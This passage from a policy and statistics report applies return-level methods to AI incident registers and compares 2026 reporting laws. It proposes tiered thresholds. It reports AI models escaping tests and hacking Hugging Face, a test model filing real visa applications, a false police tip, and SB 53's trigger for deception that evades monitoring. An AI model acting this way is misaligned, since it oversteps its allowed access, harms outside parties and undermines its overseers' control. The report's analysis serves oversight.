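and the return period is the average of x. With yearly trials, x is never less than 1, so this version fails for a one-year level just as annual maxima did. Dell'Aira and colleagues give a version in continuous time, which is the one behind the figure of 0.53 years. The level with an average wait of exactly one year is $14.7 million.

The *level based on expected number of events* is the level that incidents will exceed once, on average, during the stated period. The level for the coming year comes from replacing the current rate of 20 in the formula with 43.3, the number of logged incidents expected over that year. The result is 1 + 2 × (√43.3 − 1), or $12.2 million.

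The *design life level* is the level that the worst event in a given span of calendar years has a chosen probability of exceeding. Rootzén and Katz (2013) proposed it in *Design Life Level* for structures such as dikes, where the engineer knows roughly how long they will be in use. In their example, there is a 1 in 20 risk that the biggest flood from 2015 to 2064 will be higher than 11.5 metres. For the invented register, there is a 10% chance that the worst incident of the coming year will cost more than $39.5 million.

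The table compares the levels, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Definition | Level | Exceedances expected in the coming year | Chance of at least one | Average wait, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective return level today | 7.9 | 2.2 | 88% | 0.53 |
| One exceedance expected in the coming year | 12.2 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.83 |
| Average wait of one year | 14.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Effective return level in twelve months | 16.9 | 0.5 | 42% | 1.1 |
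| Design life level, one year and 10% | 39.5 | 0.1 | 10% | 2.1 |

If the rate stayed at 20 a year, the first four rows would all give $7.9 million. The design life level would still be higher, at $26.6 million, because a 10% chance of exceedance is a stricter condition than one expected exceedance.

### Choosing between the definitions

Rootzén and Katz have two objections to the expected waiting time. The first is that it determines the chance of an exceedance in any period only when the rate is constant. In the last row of the table, the expected waiting time is 2.1 years. With a constant rate, that would mean a 38% chance of an exceedance in the coming year, but the true chance is 10%.

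Their other objection is that the average wait depends on what happens after the period of interest. If the doubling stopped after one year, the average wait for a loss above $39.5 million would rise from 2.1 to 5.6 years, even though the coming year would be the same. Slow trends can have the same effect over longer periods. Rootzén and Katz assumed that typical flood heights and their spread grow by 0.2% of their initial values each year. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres was 251 years if the trend continued indefinitely and 788 years if it stopped in 2064.

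They also criticise using the expected number of events to set a level. A level that one event exceeds on average always has about a 63% chance of being exceeded at least once, which they call completely unacceptable if an exceedance would be a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to design a dike that way, but it matters much less for a reporting threshold, which is supposed to be crossed. An authority that wants to know how many reports to expect can use the expected number directly, and could add a design life level to tell the public how bad the worst incident of the year might be.

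The effective return level changes every year, which makes it impractical for many structures, such as dikes, that can't be altered that often. An authority can change a reporting threshold more easily, although a threshold that rises with the effective level has its own problems. The effective level also describes a single date, so an authority that set its threshold at today's level and left it there for a year would receive more than twice as many reports as it expected.

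With any definition that covers a longer period, fast growth concentrates the exceedances at the end of that period. In the example, two incidents would be expected to exceed $19.8 million in the next two years. That averages one a year, but 0.4 would be expected in the first year and 1.6 in the second.

### When a new model changes the rate overnight

The example assumes that the rate rises a little every day, but it may jump when a new model is released. Salas and Obeysekera likewise distinguish gradual trends from sudden shifts in river records.

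AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how a smooth curve can fail to predict the performance of the next models. AISI measured the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either estimate implied. In May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure the size of the jump well, because the models solved almost all of its longest tasks.

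AISI did not offer its curve as a forecast, and incidents may not increase at the same pace as task length. But anyone who fits a smooth trend to incidents faces the same difficulty. Suppose the rate in the invented register stays at 20 a year for six months, then jumps to 80 when a new model arrives, instead of doubling every six months. The table compares the effective one-year levels, in millions of dollars.

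| Date | Level with steady doubling | Level with one jump |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Just before the release | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| Just after the release | 11.6 | 16.9 |
| After 12 months | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| After 18 months, with no further release | 24.3 | 16.9 |

The smooth trend gives the right level at the start and after 12 months, but it is too high before the release, too low just after it and too high again later. The expected number of logged incidents over the first year is similar, at 43 with steady doubling and 50 with the jump. An annual forecast can therefore be fairly accurate even when the trend is wrong on most dates, provided the analyst has guessed the total change correctly. Incidents before a release do not show how large the jump will be, so any advance warning has to come from tests of the new model.

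After the release, minor incidents can reveal the jump quickly. The chance that the register receives five or more incidents in a month is only 3% at 20 incidents a year, but 79% at 80 a year. An authority that heard only about losses above the old one-year level would probably notice nothing in a given month, because even after the jump the chance of a month without such a loss would be 72%. A low recording threshold therefore helps to detect changes as well as to estimate the level, provided that better detection has not caused the increase.

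An analyst can handle jumps by estimating a separate rate for each model and keeping the same shape for all of them, since a new model's first few incidents provide almost no information about the tail. This requires knowing when the model changed, and a model can change without a change of name. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, and it completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before. Users also move to a new model gradually, so the register will contain incidents from both for some time. The authority will know which version produced each incident only if developers, who have this information, are required to report it.

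### Dividing by the amount of use

A return level stated per 100 billion queries, instead of per year, stays comparable as use grows. If the doubling in the example came entirely from more use, this level would remain at $7.9 million. But the authority would still have to forecast use to estimate how many such losses to expect in the coming year. If people now send queries at a rate of 100 billion a year, steady doubling would bring the coming year's total to 216 billion, with 2.2 expected losses above $7.9 million.

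This calculation can't correct for a more capable model, a new safeguard or better detection, because these change the number or severity of recorded incidents per query. But it can make their effects easier to see, because a change in the rate per query must come from something other than the amount of use.

The meaning of the unit can also change. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on the AISI network took 15.4 hours, and someone could have started it with a single instruction. If people replace short questions with long agent tasks, there might be fewer queries in a year but far more opportunities for harm. Agent hours are a better measure in this case, but a faster model does more in an hour. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours for the same attack, so the newer model could attempt almost three times as many attacks in the same number of hours.

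Dividing by use also assumes that incidents increase in proportion to use. This is reasonable for independent mistakes, such as wrong answers to different users, but less so for a fault that affects every customer at once, because more use makes such incidents larger rather than more frequent.

### The case for assuming that nothing changes

If the rate of incidents is changing, a stationary model, which assumes a constant rate, is wrong. It may still give better estimates than a more realistic model, because every trend adds parameters that the analyst has to estimate from the same few events. Hydrologists have argued about this for years, in papers whose titles include "Stationarity is dead" (2008), "Stationarity is immortal" (2014) and "Stationarity is undead" (2015).

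*Return Levels under Nonstationarity* (2019) compared stationary estimates with several alternatives for rainfall and floods. In one application, the stationary estimate of the hundred-year flood was 32% lower than the level based on expected waiting time and 29% lower than the one based on expected number of events. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the models with trends at least doubled the range of uncertainty. This supports caution about trend models, but it does not show that the floods were stationary. The record was too noisy to tell whether the 32% shortfall was real, and a shortfall that large would matter a great deal to someone building a dike.

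Ewans and Jonathan (2022), in *Uncertainties in estimating the effect of climate change on 100-year return value*, measured how much estimates of the hundred-year wave height vary by chance. They used 700 years of simulated ocean waves in a climate with no outside influence, so every difference between periods was natural variation. Estimates from stretches of about 50 years varied by around 15% in either direction. An earlier study had projected that climate change would raise the hundred-year wave height in the Southern Ocean by 5% to 15% by the end of the century, which is no larger than that variation.

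Ewans and Jonathan conclude that one can judge a change fairly only after measuring how much the estimates vary when there is no change. They still found general support for the changes the earlier study reported, and they argue that fitting one model with a simple trend to a whole record uses the data more efficiently than fitting separate stationary models to parts of it. They chose a straight-line trend because they expected the effect of climate change to be small compared with the uncertainty.

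The argument for stationary models depends on the change being small compared with the noise. With AI, the change may be much larger. If the rate doubles every six months, the invented register will receive about 14 incidents in the first half of the coming year and 29 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if the rate were constant.

When the rate and severity of incidents change quickly, assuming stationarity would lead to large errors, and a longer record would make them worse. Suppose the rate has doubled every six months for the past ten years and is now 20 a year. The table shows the result when an analyst knows the true scale and shape but assumes a constant rate equal to the average over the record.

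| Record used | Average logged incidents a year | Estimated one-year level | Actual exceedances expected in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past ten years | 1.4 | $1.4 million | 30 |
| Past year | 10.8 | $5.6 million | 4 |
| Past six months | 14.4 | $6.6 million | 3 |

An authority that set its reporting threshold from a ten-year record, as a stationary analysis would favour, would expect one report and receive 30. Incidents from ten years ago may still help estimate the shape of the tail, but they are of little use for estimating the current rate.

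However, the hydrologists' warning about extra parameters still applies. After one year of data, the analyst could probably tell that the rate was rising but not how fast. A 95% interval for the doubling time would run from about 3 to 27 months, using a large-sample approximation. After two years, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 7.5 months, but only if the same trend had continued throughout, and several new models would probably have appeared by then.

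The form of the trend is also uncertain. Rootzén and Katz warn that different forms can look almost the same in the record but lead to very different futures. If the rate rose from 5 to 20 over the past year, a straight line would take it to 35 over the next year, while doubling every six months would take it to 80. The resulting one-year levels, based on the expected number of events, would be $9.5 million and $12.2 million. The analyst could not tell from about a dozen incidents which form was right. The straight line that suited ocean waves is therefore harder to defend for AI, where the change is large enough for its form to matter.

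Trends in severity are harder still to estimate. Rootzén and Katz fitted models to 75 years of Australian rainfall records, letting all three parameters of the distribution change over time, and kept a trend in only one. Even then, their estimate of the design life level was 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. An AI incident register will cover a much shorter period, so an estimated trend in the shape parameter would be little more than a guess.

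A reasonable compromise is to let only the rate change, estimate it from recent months, and restart the estimate after every major release. In the example, an authority that used the past six months and recalculated every six months would still receive about twice as many reports as it expected. That error is much smaller than the one from the ten-year record, and the method doesn't depend on a particular form of trend. But the past six months would contain only about seven logged incidents, so chance alone could easily move the estimated rate by a third or more. To see how much the choice of trend matters, the authority could also calculate the level with several plausible growth rates, as Rootzén and Katz recommend for this kind of check. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks are 8 and 4.7 months, which would give expected-number levels for the coming year of $10.9 million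 and $13.8 million. Two years from now, the effective levels would be $24 million and $52 million.

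## Reporting thresholds in force in 2026 and what they catch

Current legal thresholds stay the same however often incidents occur. As of December 2026, California and the European Union (EU) require developers of frontier models to report serious failures. New York and Illinois will begin requiring such reports on January 1, 2027.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer of such a model must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

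- unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of the model, causing death or bodily injury
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

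A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also contribute materially by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

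The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the act also closely follows New York's amended RAISE Act. The three states therefore have practically the same threshold and differ mainly in how fast a developer must report. The New York column below relies on a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, and the starting date for Illinois comes from Digital Policy Alert.

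| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Already | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A designated state office | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Time limit | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Limit if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
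| First anonymised public summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

All of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that notices it months late can still report on time.

California's reporting form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require a figure for severity or exposure. An analyst with access to the reports could count them but would need more information to fit a curve to them. Outsiders will have only the yearly summaries, because all three states exempt the reports from public-records laws.

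In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these penalties don't apply to them.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and a code of practice sets out the procedure for those who sign it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the Act has four categories of serious incident, including serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Serious harm to one person can be enough, compared with more than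 50 people for California's catastrophes. The EU threshold is also much vaguer. Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measure of when harm to health becomes "serious" and would have to map every relevant obligation before they could tell whether an incident had breached one.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the breach serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

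The law's wording makes this decision understandable. The breach apparently injured nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth kind covers a model deceiving its own developer, not attacking another company, and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that break out of a test and into a company arguably show such a risk, so the decision probably involved some judgement.

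OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The company may have done so because the EU's definition is wider, or as a precaution, since companies can notify an authority even when they don't have to.

California was able to act against OpenAI despite the high reporting threshold, but only because the breach had become public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general investigated after the attack and sued the company on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, and alleged that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that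 agents had breached, which suggests that compulsory reporting played little part.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one test, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Even if this had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day reporting period would have started only in late September, when Anthropic noticed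 it.

About a week after these disclosures, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, unless an attacker's instructions are the main cause.

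The table applies this definition and California's to the year's test failures and to two incidents from the public databases. Only the first answer in the California column comes from officials, and the others are interpretations of the texts.

| Incident | Reportable in California | Control incident under the federal practices |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Probably |
| Visa applications | No, as there was no injury or large loss | Probably |
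| False police tip | No, for the same reason | Probably |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | No, as the loss was presumably far below $1 billion | Unclear, as it happened in ordinary use |
| Stabbing of three Finnish pupils, reportedly planned with ChatGPT | No, as there were three victims and no loss of control | No, as a person was in charge |

### A billion dollars as a return period

A threshold stated as an amount of harm also has a return period. The invented register, with 20 losses a year above $1 million and a scale of $1 million, gives a rough idea of how long that period might be for a billion-dollar loss. The table uses the shape estimated earlier for real cyber losses, 0.96, and the two ends of its 95% interval.

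| Shape k | One-year level | Average time between losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $9 million | 4,800 years |
| 0.96 | $18 million | 64 years |
| 1.37 | $44 million | 10 years |

The legal threshold is even harder to reach than this, because the model must also have contributed in one of the three listed ways. Other triggers would add some reports, since a single injury is enough to require one if it results from loss of control.

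With the middle estimate, there is an 86% chance that a decade will pass without a billion-dollar loss. If developers concealed half of all such losses, the chance of a decade without a report would be 92%. An authority that received no reports therefore could not tell whether developers were concealing losses. A first year with no events would not be reassuring either, because it can't rule out a true rate of nearly three a year.

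The return period could also shrink quickly. If the register's rate doubled every six months, the expected number of billion-dollar losses would reach one after a little over three years, instead of 64 years. If the doubling continued, a threshold that produces almost no reports today might produce several a year by 2031. The authority would have little warning, because the smaller losses that would show the rise are not reported to it.

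Financial regulators in the EU use much lower thresholds. For computer failures at banks and similar firms, Gomez and colleagues list thresholds that include a financial impact above €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients, and a duration of more than 24 hours. The 30-hour outage at PocketOS would have exceeded the duration threshold. If each doubling of the loss halves the rate, a threshold of $100,000 produces 10,000 times as many reports as one of $1 billion. An authority that received one report every 64 years at the $1 billion threshold would receive about 156 a year at the lower one. It could still read that many reports, and they would be enough to estimate a one-year return level.

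### Triggers without a scale

A return level only makes sense for events that analysts can rank by size. The reporting trigger for loss of control depends instead on the kind of event. SB 53 also requires death or bodily injury, but this is a yes-or-no condition, so it doesn't rank events by size either.

Such events can still have a return period. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that means at least 24 in a year, such an escape happens about every two weeks on average. But nobody can calculate a one-year return level from this, because there is no agreed measure of an escape's size.

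Analysts could invent a scale, but different scales would rank the incidents differently. Counting unwanted actions would make the 20 visa applications twenty times as bad as the one false police tip, but the tip probably posed more danger to bystanders, since it could have sent armed officers to an innocent person's home. Analysts could also measure hours without control, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in a few minutes.

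The fourth kind of incident in SB 53 involves a quantity, the increase in catastrophic risk, but nobody can measure it well. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been hiding its actions, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The law doesn't settle whether this tenfold increase is "material" or the risk is still too small to matter.

There is also good reason to have triggers without a scale. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox because it could start an epidemic. Gomez and colleagues argue for similar treatment of AI events when there is little time to act, inaction would probably lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights without ever learning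 what the thief did with them. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only when someone dies or is injured. Gomez and colleagues quote slightly wider wording that includes property damage, but it comes from the law's whistleblower provisions, as reproduced by FindLaw.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also designed their own triggers to identify incidents that need an international response, and applied them to ten incidents. An analyst first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Theft of model weights, loss of developer control, and help with weapons of mass destruction lead to immediate escalation, even if no harm has followed. For other incidents, the analyst checks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, rates the severity of the harm, and considers whether it crosses borders or is irreversible. Finally, the analyst checks for near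 misses that reveal a flaw in other systems.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign, a wave of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a political influence campaign and the poisoning of training data. Two others led to a lower-level alert, and the framework discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

The deepfakes show why it matters how an authority groups events. xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, which is too low to escalate, but the images together rated much higher. SB 53 requires the harm to arise from "a single incident" and has no rule for grouping events. If a faulty update cost 2,000 companies $600,000 each, classifying the $1.2 billion loss as catastrophic would depend on whether the state counted one incident or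 2,000.

The test's results are not entirely consistent. Gomez and colleagues write that the deepfakes and the psychological harm led to escalation because their combined severity was high enough. But they also say that neither reached level 4, the minimum for escalation, in any single category under the scale's written descriptions. The escalation seems to have depended on the raters' judgement that the scale was missing something. The test also has no independent verdict on which incidents deserved escalation, so it is useful for finding ways triggers can fail, but can't show how often they do.

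Some harms are continuous rather than a series of separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counts as an incident, it is always happening, so a trigger based on it would always be on and therefore useless. They propose treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by expecting a certain level of losses and raising the alarm when losses exceed it. An authority would then need routine data on ordinary harm to establish the normal rate, as well as reports of disasters.

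### Proposals to widen the duty

After its own models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. California's form already has a question about internal use, but this makes little difference as long as companies only have to report incidents that injure someone or amount to a catastrophe.

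A duty to report near misses would need to define them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Almost any wrong answer could have harmed someone, so this definition may be too broad for a legal duty. The federal practices define near misses more narrowly, as events that create a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

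Near misses are also awkward to enter in a severity record. In the test on ten incidents, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents rated 2 to 3 for the harm it caused and 4 to 5 for the harm it could have caused. Return levels can be calculated for either actual or potential harm, but the two kinds of rating should not go into the same curve.

The White House has used the strongest language. After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. The task force had not yet set up a process for doing so, and it then put an official from the Department of War in charge of designing one. The practices from NIST and its partner agencies are more detailed but voluntary.

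Two U.S. representatives have circulated a draft bill that would turn the three states' rules into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. If the bill copied those rules unchanged, the federal threshold would be the same as the states'.

On November 18, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent oversight and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor presented these as proposals, so SB 53's definitions still determine what developers must report.

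### The case for a narrow threshold

California's threshold is high partly because legislators made concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that met opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. Another change lowered the threshold. An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, while the final law has more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

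Opponents of state AI laws often point to their cost. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) object to complex and costly administrative processes in state AI bills generally. Investigating an incident properly takes much more work than writing a short description of it, since the federal practices call for preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agent did, finding the root cause and writing a report on the lessons. If a developer had to do all of this for every near miss, the cost would be a serious objection.

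Confidentiality is a harder problem. Hoefer observes that the most useful reports are also the most sensitive, because they may show what engineers knew and when. In Illinois, companies send their reports directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the law, and exempting reports from public-records requests doesn't change that. A narrow threshold limits how many sensitive reports a company must file, but GovAI's proposed legal protection would address the problem more directly.

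An authority could also receive more reports than it can read. If it received 5,000 near-miss reports a year and spent one working day on each, it would need about 23 full-time staff. Most of the reports might not matter, just as most published software vulnerabilities never lead to an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, stresses getting "actionable information" to the right people in time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, treats how to sort incident information as one of California's main decisions in implementing SB 53. It also calls for the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

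A high numerical threshold is also clear. A developer can usually tell whether an incident has injured more than 50 people, but reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a strange test result was a near miss. That clarity matters when failing to report can cost a developer $1 million.

These are good arguments against requiring an urgent report of every failure, but not against collecting information about smaller ones. An advocate of a federal database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggests compulsory reports for high-consequence events and voluntary ones for near misses. That would reduce the burden, but the number of voluntary reports would depend on companies' willingness to share them as well as on how often near misses happened. The experience of the AI Incident Database suggests few companies would be willing.

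In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature says incident reports serve to alert the government to emerging dangers and to monitor the effects of AI after release. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion may suit an emergency office responding to a disaster, but it is poorly suited to monitoring, which needs a steady supply of reports on less serious incidents. Those reports could arrive in a quarterly list instead of within 15 days.

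## Turning a return level into a reporting rule

An authority that wants to hear about failures well short of a billion-dollar catastrophe needs a lower threshold, and it could use a return level to choose one. Researchers have used return levels for a related purpose in *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values* (2016), which forecasts how intense the heaviest bursts of cyberattacks will be. However, no law or published proposal appears to use one to decide which AI failures a developer must report. Such a rule could take at least three forms:

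- **Frequency rule:** developers report every incident above the current one-year level, which the authority regularly recalculates.
- **Severity rule:** developers report every incident above a fixed severity, and the authority publishes how often such incidents happen.
- **Tiered rule:** developers log incidents above a low recording threshold and promptly report those above the one-year level. Independent investigators examine those above the level for a longer period.

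Engineers already have graphs for the first two ideas. Rootzén and Katz use a "Constant Risk Plot" to show how the level with a fixed probability of being exceeded changes from year to year, and a "Risk Plot" to show how the probability of exceeding a fixed level changes.

### Why the frequency rule hides worsening incidents

The frequency and severity rules respond differently to change in the invented register, which has 20 losses a year above $1 million and a shape parameter of 0.5. The severity rule here uses the starting one-year return level of $7.9 million.

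| Change since the start | Threshold under the frequency rule | Reports a year under the frequency rule | Average time between losses above $7.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many incidents | $5.3 million | 1 | 24 months |
| No change | $7.9 million | 1 | 12 months |
| Twice as many incidents | $11.6 million | 1 | 6 months |
| Every incident costs twice as much | $15.9 million | 1 | 3.7 months |
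| Twice as many, each costing twice as much | $23.3 million | 1 | 1.9 months |

The frequency rule always produces about one report a year, however often incidents occur. In the last row, AI systems cause about 6.5 losses a year above $7.9 million, but developers report only one of them. Under the original threshold, they would have had to report them all. If incidents become rarer, the threshold falls and developers have to report smaller losses than before.

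If AI incidents get worse, raising the reporting threshold to match keeps the authority's workload constant but does not protect the public from the added harm. By contrast, if floods get worse and engineers raise a dike to the new fifty-year level, the people behind it are as safe as before. Rootzén and Katz intended the Constant Risk Plot for risks that someone manages over time, such as the water level in a dam, which the operator can lower.

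The authority could publish the level each year, and a rise from $7.9 million to $23.3 million would be a clear warning. But the authority would not receive details of the 5.5 losses a year that developers no longer had to report, and those details could help prevent future losses.

Another fix is to let the threshold fall but never rise. An estimate that was too low could then lower the threshold permanently. If the authority made five independent estimates, each from a single year of the register, the lowest would probably be around half the true level, and developers would file about three reports a year instead of one. That error is tolerable, but the authority would end up with a fixed threshold set by chance.

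### A fixed severity with a changing return period

Under the severity rule, when the number of incidents doubles, the authority receives two reports a year instead of one and can announce that a loss expected once a year is now expected twice a year. In a slower example from Rootzén and Katz, a flood level with a return period of 100 years in the climate of 2015 might have a return period of 90 years in 2065 and 70 years in 2100.

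In 2011, Vogel and colleagues proposed two measures for American rivers. The first is the ratio of a future flood level to today's level for the same return period, which was above 2 to 5 in many regions. The second is the average future time between floods of the size that has a given return period today. The first measure corresponds to the moving threshold of the frequency rule, and the second to the changing return period of the severity rule.

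An authority could also automate the warning. *An Extreme Value Theory approach for the early detection of time clusters* (2010), a paper on the surveillance of Salmonella infections, calculates a return period for each new observation and checks the preceding period of that length. A higher observation in that period triggers a warning, because a period of that length should contain only one observation that high on average.

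For AI incidents, the simplest version of this method would give too many warnings. Even at a constant rate, there is a 63% chance that a larger incident happened during the period before the new one. The Salmonella paper uses estimated bounds on the return levels instead of single estimates. An authority could also wait for more incidents before raising an alarm, but it would then be slow to detect a rise in the rate. If losses above the threshold average one a year, the chance of four or more in a year is 2%, so false alarms would be rare with an alarm set at four. But if the rate doubled, the chance of an alarm in the first year would be only 14%.

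The main argument for adding a lower tier is that minor incidents reveal a change much sooner, as in the earlier example of a sudden jump. If the authority expects 20 logged incidents a year and sets the alarm at 30, the chance of a false alarm is again about 2%, but the chance of detecting a doubling within a year is 96%.

The severity rule also has drawbacks. The workload is unpredictable, and inflation lowers the threshold in real terms unless the authority adjusts it. The authority also has to choose the initial threshold. The current one-year level is a reasonable starting point because it gives a manageable number of reports, but the threshold should then stay fixed until the authority has a reason to change it.

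### Three tiers

A tiered rule for the invented register could look like this, with the five-year level as the threshold for an investigation.

| Duty | Losses above | Expected number at the start | If incidents double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a log, sent every quarter | $1 million | 20 a year | 40 a year |
| Prompt report | $7.9 million | 1 a year | 2 a year |
| Independent investigation | $19 million | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 2.5 years |

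The dollar amounts have to stay fixed, as they do under the severity rule. If they all rose with the current return levels, the tiers would have the same flaw as the frequency rule.

The top tier is the hardest to plan for because its frequency depends most on the tail. If the tail's shape parameter were 1 instead of 0.5, with the same scale, investigators would have about one case a year instead of one every five years. This is a good reason to use a five-year level rather than a fifty-year one, and to give the investigators other work in quiet years.

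The lower tiers would catch harm that current laws miss. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below California's thresholds. It presents the EU's rules for banks as a better model, because their criteria also include whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or at least two member states. An AI register could likewise have a separate recording threshold for each kind of harm.

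Events without a scale, such as the theft of a model's weights, would still need their own triggers outside the tiers.

### The triggers that other industries use

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that some reporting systems encourage reports of any possible problem, some list the types of incident to report, and some have thresholds based on outcomes, on how a system behaved, or on whether someone broke a procedure.

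The paper also collects official definitions, including these:

| Organisation | Event | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft accident | Someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Serious adverse event | Death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect |
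| FDA | Unexpected adverse event | A reaction that the drug's documentation does not list, or not at that severity |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pesticide incident | Any effect of using a pesticide that nobody expected or intended |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear accident | An unintended event whose actual or potential consequences for safety are not negligible |

None of the definitions in the collection sets a trigger by frequency. This is probably because compulsory reporting mostly deals with individual cases of serious harm, and a fatal crash needs an investigation however many others there have been that year.

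The FDA's "unexpected" criterion is the closest to a return level, because it depends on how an event differs from what the company predicted. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of expected failures before release and report any failure that was missing from the list or worse than described. This would catch a new kind of failure the first time it happened, when there is no record from which to calculate a return level. But a developer could avoid reporting by listing every failure it could think of, so someone else would have to approve the list.

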